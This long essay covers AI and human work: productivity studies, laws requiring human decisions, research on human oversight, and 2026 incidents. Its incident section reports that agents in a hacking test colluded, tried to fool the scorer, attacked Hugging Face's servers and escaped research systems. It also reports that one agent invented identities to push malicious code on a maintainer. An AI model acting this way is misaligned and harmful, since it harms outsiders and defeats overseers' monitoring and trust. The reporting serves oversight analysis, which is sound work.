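In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using records from more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. The cumulative gain in commits, or saved sets of changes, was 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

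The gain shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the increase of up to 180 per cent in coding activity led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. More apps appeared in the app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link. Software also needs human work that AI has not speeded up as much, and extra code is worth little until people have done that work. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with that elasticity, giving the two inputs equal weight, is

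$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Y* is output, *A* is the work AI has speeded up and *H* is the remaining human work. All three start at 1. Raising *A* by 180 per cent, to 2.8, raises output by only 24 per cent, and even unlimited *A* would raise it by only 26 per cent. If *H* also rises by half, output goes up by 80 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a company with plenty of AI-written code may gain more from another good reviewer than from a faster coding agent.

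Economists call such inputs complements because each is worth more when there is more of the other. Demirer and colleagues did not test the separate question of whether a human-AI team outperforms the better of the two working alone. A company can also remove the bottleneck by handing the human step to AI, which may raise output but reduces human oversight. The company that He and colleagues studied did this with part of its review.

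The 180 per cent figure may overstate AI's effect. Developers may adopt AI just as they start a large project, which matching can't fully correct for, and agents may save their work in smaller pieces than people do. The flat downloads don't show that the new apps are bad, because people have limited time to use apps.

### AI research inside the laboratories

Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder.

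In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The figure is for August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and covers work that people still supervise. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error in how they judge leadership could affect the result. The share also does not measure whether the research is better than it would have been with a person leading.

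OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could give each hour of agent work about 19 minutes. Yet over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

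That figure shows that people were often involved in successful work, but not that they were necessary to it. An intervention could be a correction that kept the task from failing or a short clarification that made little difference. To find out whether people were necessary, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks again without human help, and give some to researchers working without agents. The figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged which ones had succeeded.

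OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, though Fortune (2026) noted that the claim rests on the company's own metrics. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not be the only cause. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people decided which ideas to pursue and whether to deploy or pause a system.

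## Laws that require a human decision

The software company was free to replace some of its human reviewers with automatic approval. Lawmakers have begun to take that freedom away in employment, lending, policing and medicine. Many of the resulting laws, though often called restrictions on AI, allow AI to be used in a decision and specify what a person must do alongside it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

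The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, sorting job applications and marking exams. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, and detect anomalies
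- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely.

The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

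Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide every case. A hospital could probably use deferral, with the X-ray system deciding most images alone, if somebody could monitor the system, reverse its readings and stop it. But the power to reverse a reading may not help a patient much if nobody looks at the image until the patient returns in pain.

The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to raise average accuracy. The finding that human-AI teams often perform worse than the better of the two working alone therefore doesn't by itself show that the rule fails. But errors can also endanger health, as when a fracture is missed.

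The article's treatment of automation bias is weak because an overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and people who know about a bias can still have it. The article also leaves out under-reliance, which was the bigger problem in the clinical studies with strong AI systems.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system proposes 100 matches, of which 80 are right, and each checker confirms 90 per cent of the right matches and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

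| Checkers | Right matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| One | 72 | 6 | 86 |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 65 | 2 | 83 |

The second checker lowers overall accuracy but spares four more people a false identification, which may be worthwhile when a false match could lead to an arrest. The benefit shrinks if the same lookalikes fool both checkers. If the second checker accepts 70 per cent of the wrong matches that the first accepted, both checkers accept about four wrong matches instead of two.

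Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two checkers. The checkers may therefore work independently of each other but not of the machine, unlike the people in the hybrid confirmation tree. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

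### Bans and solely automated decisions

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. A company can't make social scoring lawful by having a manager approve each score.

Some of these bans still depend on the part people play in an assessment or decision. The ban on predicting crime covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, and exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public only under narrow exceptions, and even then nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

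Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

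Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. European data-protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee signs whatever the score implies.

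The AI Act avoids this problem in a different way. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Adding a reviewer is part of complying with the rules and doesn't exempt a system from them.

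### Dates and guidance

No developer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The AI Omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. An X-ray system that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. The eight original bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026.

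Article 14 may become narrower for some products. A new provision, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover classification and don't explain how to comply with Article 14. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements themselves, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph in its *Human oversight guideline*.

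### Firing workers in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

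Under the Act, a reviewer may use other evidence but may instead rely on the data that produced the output. This requires less than PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports, which is that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for scanning too few parcels when her scanner was faulty. A reviewer who opens the same scanning record will find the same low number and can corroborate the decision in good faith. Interviewing her colleagues might reveal the fault, but the Act lists witness interviews only as an option.

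The Act also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the score was one factor among several. However, once somebody proves in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system for discipline, the employer has to show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That makes the claim riskier, though the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let workers sue for damages, but the final Act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

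The employer must tell a fired worker that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and must give her a contact. She can request a description of the data about her that the system used, but the Act gives her no right to a new decision by someone else. The Act is also narrower than a bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered hiring and promotion too.

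### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois goes further by reserving part of a job for people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Even with a professional's approval, an AI system may not talk with clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states.

A therapist may still use AI to schedule appointments and keep records, and an AI system may draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. The client must give written consent if the system uses recorded or transcribed sessions to support her work. The Act therefore bans AI from some tasks and requires joint work on others. It doesn't apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

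| Law | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Advise or decide | Be able to monitor, override and stop it |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Propose a match | Confirm it separately, with two people in most uses |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nothing, within a banned use | Approval generally doesn't lift the ban |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Contribute, or decide alone under an exception | Decide, or in many cases review on request |
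| California, SB 947 | Recommend discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output if the employer relies on it primarily |
| Illinois, therapy law | Keep records and draft plans | Conduct therapy and approve plans |

### Ben Green's critique

The best-known argument against these rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input.

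Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Officials fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse or less fair. Asking for "meaningful" input doesn't help unless somebody can show which kinds of input improve decisions.

He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, which makes it easier to adopt tools it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the developer and the managers who bought the system.

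Green proposes instead to move oversight from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would restrict governments more than requiring a person to sign off on decisions, so Green's critique does little to support the case for fewer restrictions.

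### Can overseers catch an algorithm's errors?

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI, which is one aim of European oversight rules. They asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations that they could reject. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender and others from a system designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but the participants' own prejudices still influenced those decisions.

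*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for race. 528 people chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group up to 90 per cent of the time. The candidates were equally qualified on paper, so following the AI never meant choosing a visibly worse candidate.

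This kind of bias is hard for any single overseer to see. Suppose a system chooses between equally qualified men and women and picks the man 60 per cent of the time. A manager who sees ten pairs can expect it to pick about six men, but a fair system would pick at least six in about 38 per cent of such samples. An auditor with 1,000 pairs would expect about 600 men, which a fair system would almost never produce. Even careful overseers who judge one case at a time may therefore miss the bias because they have too little data. That supports Green's preference for institutional checks, at least for discrimination.

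Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who had legal authority to override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10 per cent did better. A rule that gives every judge the same power to override treats these two groups alike. An agency could tell them apart by measuring the results of each judge's overrides, though limiting some judges' discretion on that basis would raise legal problems.

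A randomised trial of a different risk tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to human decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that showing a judge the tool's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. A law requiring a human decision would therefore have prevented harm here, even though the AI did not help the judge. The comparison with the algorithm alone is less certain, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

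People sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers, who had other information about each family, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad. There is strong evidence that people often can't detect bias from individual cases, but weaker evidence that they can't detect errors when they have independent information.

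His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to check. A researcher would need to show that agencies adopt algorithms they would reject if no person signed the decisions. None of these experiments tests this.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of human decisions can accept most of this evidence and still want the rules. They may want to hold someone accountable for a decision, give the affected person a way to challenge it, or treat that person as more than a data point. Sen. McNerney, who sponsored the California law, argued mostly for control, and his office quotes him as saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". In Illinois, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) reports that officials also wanted to protect therapists' jobs. An experiment on accuracy can't refute any of these purposes, but each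 can be tested in other ways.

An organisation can test its overseers by mixing cases with known wrong answers into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, an auditor would have to follow 10,000 cases to see about ten natural failures, but she could plant 100 in a week. She should also count the correct answers that overseers reject, and make sure that planted cases never reach a patient or worker. One weakness is that frequent planted errors may make overseers more alert than usual. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes tests ranging from simple checklists, which can confirm that a stop button exists but not that anyone would press it in time, to empirical studies of this sort.

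**Accountability.** Requiring a person's signature identifies someone to blame, but she can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the time, information and authority to change it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a machine she barely controlled. An auditor could measure how long reviewers spend on each case, and check whether managers penalise them for overriding the system and who faces consequences after a serious error. If reviewers never disagree with the system, or lose their jobs for doing so, the requirement for a human decision has not provided accountability, even if the decisions are accurate.

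A right to appeal should be judged by whether people who received a wrong decision can get it corrected. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. If a tenth of the people affected by those errors appeal and reviewers correct 80 per cent of their cases, 40 errors are corrected and 460 remain. Accuracy rises only from 95 to 95.4 per cent, but the right to appeal matters greatly to those 40 people. Of the remaining errors, 450 were never appealed, so the low number of appeals is a bigger problem than the reviewers' judgement. Researchers could randomly vary how agencies explain the right to appeal, then compare who uses it and how often reviewers correct real errors.

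**Dignity.** Surveys and experiments can test whether people feel more respected when a person decides their case, and whether they still do after learning that the person spent 20 seconds on it. Whether people are owed a human decision is a moral question that this evidence can't settle. Someone who believes they are can accept some loss of accuracy, but having a person automatically sign the machine's output doesn't meet the obligation.

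Illinois could compare employment, fees and waiting times for therapists with those in similar states without such a law. If the law protects therapists' jobs but leaves more people without any therapy, it benefits therapists while harming the patients it is meant to protect.

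## Incident reports and development pauses in 2026

Requiring a person to check an AI system's output protects people only if the check comes before any harm. An AI agent can take hundreds of actions before it returns a result, and some may affect people who have nothing to do with the task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that agents had attacked or tried to deceive outsiders during tests. Their reports are evidence on whether people can rely on an agent to share the purpose of a task they give it.

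### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

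On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises its technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

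Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### The goal assigned and the goal pursued

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack. An agent that shared this goal would have reported that its task was impossible, since a false pass would spoil the measurement. The agents on the message board tried to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer did not check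 how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR used an AI classifier to study the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all showed some interest in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. In its summary, OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test without doing the assigned task.

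METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was intended. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and none did.

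Clearer instructions might therefore not have helped much. The machine in an assistance game has a reason to ask the person, but these agents asked each other for permission. One wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent told it to. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Being good at cooperation does not make agents safe if they use it to help each other against the people who set the task.

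OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of training agents to work together on other tasks. It also found that an earlier training run had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. This is the problem, described earlier, with using training to produce a shared goal.

People also missed chances to stop the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.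 Staff began stopping the runs on 19 July, six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove confidential details. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR could not rule out that these copies had misled it. It also did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

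Of the 1,200 agents that found the message board, 700 became attackers, or 58 per cent. This figure excludes agents that never found the board, so it does not measure the chance that any given agent will commit a crime. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5 per cent of the total, though most of the others were not invited to join. The 700 agents also read each other's messages, so they were not independent cases.

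OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The July figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, though even a much lower rate can matter over many runs. If these safeguards cut failures from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce 100 failures.

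### Ten runs out of 122

The total number of runs is clearer for AISI's tests. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to separate the results by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
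| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of runs overall, 21 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 and 3 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models took none in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of an unsanctioned action, 44 runs would still produce none about one time in ten. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

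In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainer had no role in AISI's test and was reviewing a proposed change. This kind of review became less common at the software company that doubled its output with AI.

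AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to test the models at their most capable. The public doesn't get the models in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the permitted limits. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

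AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. An explicit rule might not have been enough, since many agents in ExploitGym ignored an instruction to use only the specified weakness. AISI cannot tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. It would be more worrying if the agent had knowingly put the task ahead of real people than if it had mistaken them for part of the test.

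### What the companies paused

| Restriction | What it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | GPT-6 Astra released in September |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
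| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training environments | Tighter rules for evaluations |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | Restart planned for January |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it achieves. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. The break-in was one reason, and another was early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

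OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The agents obtained only public information, but in one case they reposted it elsewhere on the internet. The immediate cause of the pause seems to have been a separate incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September.

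In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters' account adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the failure seen in July, but OpenAI found it before releasing the model. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later shows that OpenAI was satisfied with the newer model, but an outsider would need both models' test results to judge how much had changed.

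Anthropic reported its summer restrictions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause in training environments lasted several weeks. By November, Anthropic had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced that the next model's initial training would be delayed by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security work is not far enough along by January.

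### What resumed, and on what terms

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Before that, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The problem therefore went well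 beyond Hugging Face, but the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

The new limits still let people use agents for research. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central control that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. Every job that uses an agent needs an approved argument that it is safe. A second model monitors frontier models during training and can order a stop. If the control fails, frontier research models stop working until it is restored. The control resembles the separate stop mechanism that Carey recommended, though the monitoring model can still miss something.

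AISI now requires its staff to justify giving agents internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. These measures limit agents' autonomy without ending the tests.

### How much the pauses achieved

Nobody can say what the August and September pauses prevented, because there is no comparable case in which OpenAI kept training. Each pause also coincided with repairs, new monitoring and changes to training, any of which could have reduced the risk. The evidence for the September pause is somewhat better, because OpenAI found and closed real escape routes before it restarted. It might have found them without stopping, but the models in training would have had more time to find them too.

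The August measures did not prevent the September incident, but they may have made it less serious. In July, agents used the message board for 11 days before staff began stopping the runs, whereas in September, OpenAI says, its monitor caught the model and the company contained the problem. Two incidents are too few for a fair comparison, but they suggest that continuous monitoring may matter more than the length of a pause. Employees at both companies also told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, so the repairs had not solved the problem.

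One of OpenAI's changes is meant to improve how people and agents work together. The company is training agents to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop, and now rewards them for doing so. If this works, an agent given an impossible task would go back to the person who set it before looking for ways around the rules. OpenAI could test this by giving agents tasks it knows to be impossible, with someone available to answer questions, and counting how many ask. The test should also include tasks that are merely difficult, because an agent that gives up on those too would be safe but not very useful.

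## Arguments for cooperation and for restriction

OpenAI responded to the break-in by training its agents to bring problems to people and by limiting what the agents could do. Most writers who argue for cooperation or restriction also want some of both. They disagree mainly about whether people will still have something to contribute once AI is better than they are at nearly everything.

### Trade among many intelligences

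*WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, argues for voluntary cooperation between people and AI systems. The institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, argues that civilisation already works like a superintelligence, pooling the knowledge of millions of people and organisations. In its view, civilisation serves human interests because voluntary dealings leave each party better off by its own standards. The institute wants AI systems to join as specialists that trade with people and with each other.

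The institute fears a single AI dominating the world. People would then depend on that AI having the right values, and a nuclear power that expected this might attack first. The institute's model for avoiding this is the US Constitution, whose drafters made institutions check each other because they couldn't count on good rulers. The institute argues that if an AI can reach its goals only with other parties' consent, people need not worry much about what those goals are.

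Most of the difficulty lies in that condition. The chapter assumes that people have already made computers secure, that no single party grows to nearly the size of everyone else combined, and that machines able to act in the physical world keep each other in check. Each of these conditions would limit what an AI can do, so this kind of cooperation depends on restrictions.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the hope that AI systems will check each other, since hundreds of agents joined in and hardly any considered alerting a person. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, while the institute imagines systems with different goals and owners. A fairer test would mix agents from several developers. The institute also warns that agents able to inspect each other's code could make binding promises that people can't, and so cooperate better with each other than with people.

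### Improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) apply the idea of joint work to AI research. The two Meta researchers oppose the goal of "self-improving" AI, which would develop its own successors without people. They want developers to measure how well an AI works with human researchers on tasks such as choosing problems and designing experiments, and then to train for those skills as they now train for coding. They expect this to be both faster and safer than self-improvement.

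They offer no experiment, and the claim about speed may hold only for a while. Suppose a research cycle takes one day of human judgement and nine days of work that AI can speed up. Leaving the person out shortens the cycle from ten days to nine, so including her speeds up research only if she makes each cycle at least about 11 per cent more likely to succeed. Once AI does the other work ten times faster, the cycle takes 1.9 days with her and 0.9 without, so she has to more than double the success rate. A company in a race would then be tempted to leave her out even if her judgement was as good as ever.

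Weston and Foerster also concede that AI will eventually surpass people "in all task metrics", yet they want people to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision. Once that happens, people can be necessary only for some reason other than skill, such as their right to decide what the research is for. Competition won't protect that right, so a law or an agreement between companies would have to.

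### Steering AI towards workers

Some economists worry more about what companies build than about who does the research. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI designed to imitate people makes workers easy to replace, so they lose bargaining power and political influence. He argues that if AI lets people do new things, they can still insist on a share of the gains. He thinks engineers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to choose imitation.

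Taxes can give employers an incentive to automate a job even when a worker costs less before tax. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $110. If the government taxes labour at 25 per cent and equipment at 5 per cent, the employer pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine, and so chooses the machine. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), propose taxing labour and equipment more equally and spending more public money on technology that makes workers' expertise more useful.

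These policies would steer AI without banning it, but they work best when workers and machines cost about the same. If a machine can do a job for far less than a worker, taxing them equally won't save the job. A worker can also become more accurate with AI and still earn less, if the same system lets many other people do her job. Better performance with AI in experiments is therefore not enough to show that AI is good for workers.

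### Limits that leave room for people

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to restrict only AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he calls the rest "Tool AI" and wants companies to keep building it. People would still make the important decisions, and any autonomy would need a guarantee, meaning a numerical estimate of how likely failure is and reasons to believe it. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a system can be shut down, though such proofs now work only for short programs and simple properties.

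The line Aguirre draws may be hard to maintain. He admits that greatly increasing any one of the three features tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A company could therefore build most of what he wants to prevent while calling it a tool.

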